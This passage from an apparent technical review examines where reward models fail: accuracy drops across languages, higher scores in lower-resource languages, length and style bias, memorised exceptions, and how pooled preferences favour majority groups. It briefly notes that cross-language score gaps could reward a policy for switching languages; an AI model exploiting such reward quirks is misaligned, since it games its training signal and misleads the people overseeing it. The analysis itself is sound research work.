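Accuracy can fall much further between languages than it did between these two dialects. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They had people check the translations and removed pairs that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

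In a test of more than 20 models, generative reward models, which are language models prompted to compare two answers, lost 3 points on average relative to English and 6 at most. Reward models with a trained head, and language models trained with DPO, lost more than 8 points on average and about 13 at most. Each model's drop is averaged over all the languages, so the drop in its worst language can be much larger.

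| Model | Average over languages | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (generative) | 75.5% | French, 77.6% | Korean, 73.2% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward head) | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (reward head) | 70.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B (reward head) | 66.9% | Portuguese, 75.2% | Hindi, 56.3% |

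URM and Llama 3.1 70B have nearly the same average score, but URM's score on its worst language is 9 points lower. The benchmark has about 2,870 pairs per language, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so the gaps of 15 points or more are not due to chance.

Translation errors account for some of the gap. When Gureja and colleagues replaced translations from NLLB, a weaker system, with those from Google Translate, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points. A bad translation can also change which response is better. Native speakers agreed with the original labels on 98.0% of the Spanish pairs they checked and 94.2% of the Hindi pairs. By the formula for unreliable ratings in the previous section, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% in both languages would score about 79% in Spanish and 77% in Hindi. Tülu 2.5 scored 74.8% in Spanish and 56.3% in Hindi, so wrong labels can explain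 only a small part of that difference.

The drop also varied by type of prompt. On ordinary chat prompts, URM lost 21 points relative to English, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2. Reasoning prompts, where an answer is usually right or wrong, had the smallest average loss, at about 2 points for the ten best models.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy again on Gureja and colleagues' benchmark, in English and 22 other languages, though they say professional human translators translated it. The table gives their accuracy figures for four reward models. The average excludes English.

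| Reward model | Chat: English | Chat: average of others | Chat: lowest | Safety: English | Safety: average of others | Safety: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98% | 96.5% | Chinese, 90% | 92% | 84.9% | Greek, Hindi and Persian, 80% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97% | 85.2% | Hebrew, 56% | 90% | 83.5% | Hebrew, 75% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 80.7% | Japanese, 70% | 93% | 84.5% | Ukrainian, 77% |
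| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99% | 89.7% | Hebrew, 74% | 93% | 86.7% | Arabic, 79% |

The gap between English and the average of the other languages is still 6 to 9 points on safety prompts, and it ranges from 1.5 to 12 points on chat. URM's accuracy on Hebrew chat is 56%, hardly better than guessing, although the paper calls accuracy uniformly high across languages.

Each of these figures seems to rest on about 100 pairs. If a model's true accuracy were 85% in all 22 languages, the lowest measured value could easily be around 78% by chance, so chance could explain most of the lowest safety figures. The Hebrew chat result is far too low to be explained this way. The 2026 measurements cover four reward models, all from 2024, so they don't show whether newer ones have narrowed the gap.

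### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

Zhou and colleagues' study mainly compares how high the scores are in different languages. The four reward models, and four language models prompted to rate from 1 to 5, scored the same responses in all 23 languages. Responses in lower-resource languages, which have less text available for training, tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was −0.81. Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi had the highest averages and English had the lowest. The pattern has exceptions, such as Indonesian, whose average was as low as that of Chinese.

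These level shifts matter when a developer applies one cut-off to every language. With the cut-off at the median score, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 20 percentage points on reasoning prompts and 43 on Chat Hard across the four reward models. On safety prompts, Skywork-LLaMA accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although its accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse of the two responses, which agreed that it does, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it would have passed the cut-off only in Ukrainian.

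Two judges from 2025 showed the same pattern, with an acceptance gap of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B. In policy training, such gaps could reward a model for switching languages.

### Why higher scores can accompany lower accuracy

Suppose the gap between the chosen and rejected scores varies between pairs with a normal distribution, with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The accuracy is then

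$$A = \Phi(\delta/\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say that in English the chosen responses average 2 and the rejected ones −2, while in another language the averages are 2 and 0. The second language has the higher scores overall, but its gap is 2 instead of 4. If $\tau$ is 3 in both, accuracy is 91% in English and 75% in the other language.

Zhou and colleagues may have observed something close to this example, because they averaged scores over rejected responses only. A reward model that is worse at distinguishing good responses from bad ones in Hebrew than in English would give both middling scores in Hebrew. Its scores for bad responses would then be higher than in English, even if it did not score Hebrew higher in general. URM fits this description. On chat, its average normalised score for rejected responses was 1.56 in Hebrew and 0.71 in English, and its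 accuracy was 56% in Hebrew and 97% in English.

The spread of the scores also supports this. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English but only about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Scoring the chosen responses as well would show how much of the effect is a level shift, which would raise both scores, and how much is poorer discrimination, which would raise the rejected response's score and lower the chosen one's.

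Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, found that ordinary language models favour safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in some languages than in English. They translated 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and measured the difference in average log-probability per token, which they treat as an implicit reward. For LLaMA-3.1 the difference was 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and 0.04 in Bengali. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because tokenizers tend to split text in lower-resource languages into more tokens, and dividing by more tokens shrinks the difference. But harmful prompts also succeeded 55% of the time in Bengali, compared with 9% in English, so the model probably does distinguish safe from unsafe answers less well in Bengali.

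Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the probability that the underlying language model assigned to the whole response, with lower probability meaning more uncertainty. Languages with less probable responses did get higher scores on average, and other measures of uncertainty gave similar results. But the relationship was inconsistent within a single language. On chat prompts, three of the four models tended to give less probable responses lower scores. Language also predicted the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt category. Uncertainty therefore explains at most part of the difference in scores between languages.

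The results on AAL also suggest that reward models don't score unfamiliar text higher in general. Preference datasets contain little AAL, yet text machine-translated into AAL scored lower than mainstream English. Reward models may treat AAL as English with mistakes, whereas Hindi doesn't look like faulty English. Scarce data could then lower accuracy on both, even though scores rise for Hindi and fall for AAL.

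Developers can remove much of the level shift by subtracting each language's average offset. For the four reward models, this cut the average acceptance gap from 33 points to 12. However, the correction requires knowing a response's language, which can be hard to identify when a text mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. The correction also does not improve accuracy, so URM's accuracy on Hebrew chat would still be close to chance.

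## On which prompts and response pairs do reward models fail most?

Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of prompt, even when every prompt is in mainstream English. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, partly because of the format. In five of the categories, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a model must give the correct one the highest score. Guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs.

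In Factuality, the incorrect responses contain factual errors, and in Focus they drift off topic. For each Safety prompt, either helping or refusing is correct. In Precise Instruction Following, the correct response obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and the other three break it. The sixth category, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the differences among the right ones.

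| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
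| Claude Opus 4 (generative) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 91.8 | 97.6 |

These models all date from 2024 or 2025. Precise instructions were the worst category for all 21 top models in Malik and colleagues' list, at 18 to 40 points below each model's average. The category has only 160 prompts, which gives a margin of error of up to 8 points. That makes the order of models with similar scores uncertain, but it is too small to explain the gap. The category's small size would also make the failure easy to miss in an average weighted by number of prompts. The benchmark weights each category equally, and weighting by prompts instead would raise QRM's average from 77% to about 83%.

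A reward model's accuracy is lower when it has to pick the best of four responses than when it picks the better of two. Suppose a model's scores for correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed with the same spread. QRM's 37% accuracy on sets of four, which is only slightly better than chance, would then correspond to about 62% on pairs, and Skywork's 66% to about 83%.

Reward models probably do badly in this category because a response's general quality doesn't show whether it is correct. Malik and colleagues used code to check whether each response obeyed its constraint, then read the examples to make sure that obeying it had not spoiled the answer. If the constraint is to avoid the letter "u", for example, the three incorrect responses can be accurate, polite and well organised but still contain it. A model that scored only general quality would pick the correct response about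 a quarter of the time.

### When the best answer depends on the user

Real users want a particular style much more often than they want a letter banned. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to requests for a style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to one response. In a task about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition went with a short, formal response, and a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop went with a long, casual one.

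In this design, each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so every pair of responses occurs twice, with opposite labels. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked the four responses in any fixed order would therefore score exactly at chance, with 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best of four.

| Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average on pairs | Best of four |
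|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.7 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier (generative) | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 56.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 31.1 |

Of the 24 configurations tested, the Skywork model was the most accurate on pairs. Its 49% on best of four is in line with its accuracy on pairs, since 70% on pairs implies about 47% on best of four under the same normal assumption as before. The DPO model barely used the stated preference.

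Each model scores only 1 to 4 points lower on the worst category here than on average, so all four subjects are similarly hard. The Skywork model's result is close to the 50% it scored on precise instructions in RewardBench 2, where it picked the right response to Safety and Focus prompts about 95% of the time. Reward models seem to do worst when the right response depends on a specific demand in the prompt, and well when one response is better for nearly everyone.

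Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank the responses, was almost equally accurate but kept the same order in only 16% of cases. But consistency means little without accuracy. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, and the DPO model kept the same order in 59% of cases.

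Language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and responses, and the model that wrote the prompts was shown the responses they were meant to match. Real users probably state their preferences less explicitly, which would make those preferences harder to follow.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a dataset that records what real users wanted from the answers to their questions. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a language model from Google, wrote one response that met those wants and one that deliberately avoided them.

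| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (generative) | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (generative) | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.1 (generative) | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |

No model in the study scored above 76% on any subject. But the models saw only the question and the responses, not the user's profile, so the test measures how often a general idea of a good answer matches what one person wanted. It doesn't test whether models can follow a preference they know about. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between general and individual preferences. General quality may also contribute, since human annotators rated the chosen responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

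Supplying the profile isn't an easy fix. Ma and colleagues report that adding a user's raw history to the input made standard reward models less accurate, because they hadn't been trained on anything like it. Elle got a similar result by describing a demographic group in the prompt.

### When style favours the wrong response

A reward model can also fail on an ordinary prompt because the worse response looks better. *RM-Bench* (2024) measures this with about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect responses. Each set of three has a concise response, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists.

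Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how researchers divide these into three groups. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect one in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. A model that scored only elaborateness would get 100% on Easy pairs, 50% on Normal pairs by guessing, and 0% on Hard pairs, for an average of 50%.

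RM-Bench's developers tested nearly 40 reward models and concluded that even the best ones struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong response. A score near 50% on Hard pairs doesn't mean that a model is guessing, however. In the last section's formula for accuracy, $\delta$ was the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores and $\tau$ was its spread. Let $\delta$ now be the part of the gap that comes from content, and let $s$ be the amount that style adds or subtracts:

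$$A_{\text{easy}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta + s}{\tau}\right), \qquad A_{\text{hard}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - s}{\tau}\right)$$

Accuracy on Hard pairs is 50% when $s$ equals $\delta$. Such a model can distinguish good content from bad, but it gives style equal weight.

### Pairs in which the shorter response won

Length is the simplest style cue to study, because researchers can split any preference dataset by it. Suppose labellers chose the longer response in 70% of pairs. A model that always picks the longer response is right on 70% of all pairs, but on 100% of the pairs in which the longer response won and 0% of the rest. A model that ignored length and was right on 70% of each group would have the same average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be 70%.

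Training on average loss favors this rule. If a model can use only length, it minimizes the average loss by scoring the longer response higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which gives that response a predicted 0.7 probability of winning. The loss is then 0.36 on pairs in which the longer response won and 1.20 on the others. A model that scores all responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so the rule lowers the mean loss to 0.61 but greatly raises the loss on pairs in which the shorter response won.

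In real datasets the imbalance is usually milder. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that always choosing the longer answer was right on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset labelled by people, 59.6% of pairs from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide the label, and 63.1% of pairs in a set of machine-labelled dialogues. Trained reward models scored 61.5%, 70% and 80% on the same three tasks. On WebGPT, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was only about 6 points better than choosing the longer answer.

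Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the two groups separately. They trained standard reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and tested them on another 5,000. The longer response was preferred in 58% of the test pairs.

| Model the reward model started from | All pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won |
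|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

The gaps are 24 and 33 points. The smaller group has about 2,100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the Gemma model did slightly worse than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

The formula for style gives a rough estimate of how much weight length had. The Qwen model's two accuracies correspond to $\delta/\tau = 0.52$ and $s/\tau = 0.35$, so length counted about two-thirds as much as everything else in the responses. For the Gemma model the values are 0.41 and 0.47, so length counted more than content. If length had no effect, the formula predicts accuracy of about 70% on both groups for Qwen and 66% for Gemma, almost the same as the averages in the table. The average is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model depends on length. When Zhao,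 Cai and colleagues trained the Qwen model to ignore length, its gap shrank to 8 points, but its average changed by only 0.4.

This calculation assumes that content is equally easy to judge in both groups, which may not be true. People often prefer a longer answer because it explains more, and the pairs in which they chose the shorter one may include more close calls and careless labels. Even a model with no length bias would then be less accurate on those pairs. But close calls and random labelling errors can only lower accuracy towards 50%, so they can't explain accuracy below 50%.

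### Reward models that ignore the picture

Some reward models score answers to questions about images. These answers should depend on the image, so a reward model that uses only the text is relying on a shortcut. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) added a linear reward head to InternVL2-8B, a model that takes both images and text as input. They trained it separately on three preference datasets, then tested each version on all three.

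A reward model averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. The version trained on the POVID dataset had the largest drop, from 100.0% on POVID's own test pairs to 47.8% on one of the other datasets.

The researchers then removed the images from training and testing. Average accuracy on the models' own datasets fell by only 1.2 points, so the text alone was almost enough to predict the label. Length was not the main cue, because the text-only models remained highly accurate on test sets with balanced lengths. In POVID, a language model created the rejected responses by inserting false details into good answers. These details were often irrelevant to the question, and a reward model could learn to penalize irrelevant detail without checking the image.

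To measure how much the full models relied on such cues, Li, Wen and colleagues split the pairs from unfamiliar datasets into those the text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The full models, which also received the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of datasets.

This method finds a worst group without anyone having to name the shortcut, but it probably exaggerates the shortcut's effect. Some of the pairs that a text-only model gets wrong are hard for any model, and some have bad labels. Two copies of the full model, trained with different random seeds, would also tend to fail on the same pairs. Using one copy to split the test set for the other would show how much of the 39.5 points is due to this overlap. The drop between datasets doesn't depend on the split,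 and is stronger evidence that the models learned something that didn't transfer.

### Memorised exceptions

A reward model that relies on length should have trouble with training pairs in which the shorter response won. But a large network can learn those pairs individually, which lowers the training loss without changing how it treats new pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested for this by measuring how far a model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. The measure is called counterfactual memorisation:

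$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big]}_{\text{training memorisation}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{test generalisation}}$$

If reward models give the chosen response a probability of 0.9 when they have trained on the pair and 0.3 when they haven't, the pair's score is the difference, 0.6. A pair with 0.95 in both cases scores zero, but so does a pair with 0.3 in both cases, so we also need to look at the two probabilities separately.

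To estimate them, the researchers trained the same reward model, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They split the data by user, so a model that hadn't seen one of a person's pairs hadn't seen any of that person's judgments. They did this for about 58,000 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 137,000 from Community Alignment, a similar collection in which all the responses to a prompt come from the same chatbot. A smaller run with a larger Llama model gave similar results.

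They then described each response by 84 features, including length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from the differences between the two responses. The reward models tended to do well on pairs they had not seen when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but tended to need to memorise the pair when it was shorter or simpler. In the PRISM dataset, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models also readily preferred answers that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

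An earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues supports this. They tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that when a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favoured the longer response.

The models memorised more than exceptions to a rule. A large margin between the two human ratings, which usually marks an easy pair, was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since a good model should memorise the subtle cases and get the obvious ones right by general rules. Their training objective for the PRISM dataset used the margin directly, which may have caused some of the effect, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective did not include the margin.

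The models also picked up quirks of how each dataset was made. In the PRISM dataset, they learned which chatbots people usually preferred and memorised the pairs in which a favourite lost. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on new pairs than on training pairs when the pairs came from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these participants' English or choice of topics. Almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, so we can't separate the effect of education from the effect of the recruitment round.

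These results are associations, since the researchers did not, for instance, change the length of a response and retrain. The individual scores are also noisy because each pair had five held-out runs. The features explained 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation.

Even so, memorisation explains why a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of accuracy on the worst group. In the example where the longer response won 70% of the time, suppose a reward model is right on 99% of the training pairs in each group. On new pairs it relies on length, and is right on 90% of those where the longer response won and 40% of the others. Its average accuracy drops from 99% to 75%, which looks like ordinary overfitting, but its accuracy on the worst group drops by 59 points. Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifiers failed in the same way.

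Testing on new pairs from the same source reveals the problem only if the source contains enough exceptions. POVID's test set had almost none, so the researchers didn't see the problem in a reward model that scored 100% on it until they tested the model on another dataset.

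## Why does training on pooled preferences favour the majority?

Response length can cause a reward model to mispredict which response people prefer, but sometimes people disagree with each other. Ordinary training then favours the majority's preference, usually without the developers having decided that it should.

### One score gap for two groups

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer B with probability 0.9. Everyone labels the same number of pairs, and the reward model doesn't see who labelled what. It therefore learns from the pooled rate at which A wins:

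$$p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Write $d$ for A's score minus B's. The mean Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \mathcal{L}'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.74$, which gives $d = \log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. A has the higher score, so the model always picks A. This choice matches 90% of the majority's labels and 10% of the minority's, for an average accuracy of 74%.

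Minimising the worst group's loss instead gives a very different answer. The two groups' losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maj}}(d) = \log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.1d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}(d) = \log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.9d$$

At $d = 1.05$ the majority's loss is 0.41 and the minority's is 1.24. The minority's loss is the larger one when $d$ is positive, the majority's is larger when $d$ is negative, and in both cases the larger loss falls as $d$ moves towards zero. The larger loss is therefore smallest at $d = 0$, where both are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A and B then have the same score, so the model has learned nothing about either group and can only guess. It agrees with half of each group's labels, which is 40 points more for the minority and 40 points less for the majority than at $d = 1.05$.

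Collecting more labels from the minority doesn't help either, as long as the model still has only one score per response.

| Second group's preference | Its share of the labels | Pooled rate for A | Score gap | First group's accuracy | Second group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with probability 0.9 | 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 90% | 10% |
| B, with probability 0.9 | 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 90% | 10% |
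| B, with probability 0.9 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B, with probability 0.9 | 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 | 10% | 90% |
| A, with probability 0.9 | 20% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

Adding data from the second group shrinks the score gap but changes no choices until that group supplies more than half of the labels. Every choice then flips, and the first group becomes the worst-served one.

In the last row, the rare group shares the majority's preferences, so pooling does not harm it. The model can still be inaccurate for such a group if it has too little of the group's data, but adding more reduces the error. If 70% of the group's members prefer A, most labels in a sample of five will favour B about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for a sample of 25. Developers can distinguish a shortage of data from a difference in preferences by adding labels from the group and measuring the model's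 accuracy for everyone else. That accuracy should hold steady or rise if the groups agree, but it will eventually fall if they disagree.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general version of this result. They first show that training on pooled labels fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels, as in the calculation of 0.74. They then bound the distance between the pooled reward model's weights $\phi^*$ and the weights $\phi_u^*$ that would suit group $u$:

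$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the labels and $D$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. It is the distance between the preference probabilities of group $u$ and some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group except $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preference probabilities.

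In the 80–20 example, that distance is 0.8. For the minority, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the difference between the pooled rate of 0.74 and the minority's own rate of 0.10. For the majority, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the difference between the majority's own rate of 0.90 and the pooled rate.

The theorem itself concerns the policy. It compares a policy trained on the pooled reward with one trained on group $u$'s own reward, and measures how much worse the first does on that group's version of the training objective:

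$$\text{Gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and $L$ depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives any response. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features of limited size, data are unlimited, every response has at least some minimum probability, and one group is uniquely far from the rest.

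The last step of the published proof seems to leave $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared where it should use the square of the first bound. Squaring the product lowers the guaranteed loss, since the product is below 1 (from 0.64 to 0.41 for the minority in the example). The bound is still above zero, so the conclusion doesn't change.

For small groups, the bound depends much more on the distance $\epsilon$ than on group size. If a group's share falls from 20% to 1%, $1-\eta_u$ rises only from 0.8 to 0.99, while doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the product. Two opposed groups of equal size both have a positive gap, so disagreement is the underlying problem and being a minority makes it worse.

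"Impossibility" here means that one reward function, with no information about who is asking, can't be ideal for every group when groups disagree. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be in practice. Hidden representations have thousands of entries, many of them strongly correlated, so $\lambda$ may be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Their experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student could understand. They then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the users.

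| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

From the first row to the last, the minority's accuracy falls by 28 points, but the weighted average doesn't fall at all. Most of the drop has happened by 2:1, which fits the sudden switch in the worked example. All the published accuracies are consistent with 250 test pairs per group, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points. The 42% is therefore probably a real below-chance result, which a lack of data can't explain.

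The first row doesn't match the worked example, where equal groups end up at 50%. This is probably because the simulated users agreed about many pairs, since a muddled answer is bad for both schoolchildren and PhD students. When the groups disagree about a pair, a model can match only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, an average of 68.6% means they agreed on at least 37% of them.

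### More than two responses: the Borda count

With three or more responses to a prompt, pooled training doesn't always favour the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They proved that Bradley-Terry training over hidden context ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response.

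Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace the key identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry themselves. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero. For a response $y$ compared with randomly drawn responses $z$, this means

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

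The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' appendix has a small example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. 60% of people rank them X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Y, Z, X, and 10% rank them Z, Y, X. X therefore beats Y 60% of the time and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Counting only comparisons with the other two responses, the Borda counts are

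$$X: \frac{0.6+0.6}{2} = 0.60, \qquad Y: \frac{0.4+0.9}{2} = 0.65, \qquad Z: \frac{0.4+0.1}{2} = 0.25$$

Solving for the scores gives about 1.03 for X, 1.17 for Y and 0 for Z, so the reward model ranks Y first, although 60% of people prefer X to Y.

| Share of people | Their ranking | Accuracy if the model ranks Y, X, Z (Borda) | Accuracy if the model ranks X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | X, Y, Z | 67% | 100% |
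| 30% | Y, Z, X | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | Z, Y, X | 33% | 0% |
| Everyone | | 63% | 70% |

The Borda ranking has the lower average accuracy but the higher worst-group accuracy. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

Many developers collect several judgments per pair and keep only the majority vote, which can remove this protection. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. X wins both of its contests, so the model ranks X first, then Y, then Z, and the smallest group's accuracy drops to zero. In the 80–20 example, majority voting turns a pooled rate of 0.74 into 1, so the score gap can grow far beyond 1.05.

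The Borda ranking also depends on which other responses were compared. Without Z, X would beat Y. Adding near-copies of Z would increase Y's lead, because Y beats each copy 90% of the time and X beats each only 60% of the time. The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like X best falsely ranked Y last, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.35 and X would come first.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models compute every score from the same weights. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward head on fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are, and networks that also adjust their features have more freedom. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability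 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can prevent the failure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO uses the same pooled comparisons, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the aggregation problem.

### How much people care

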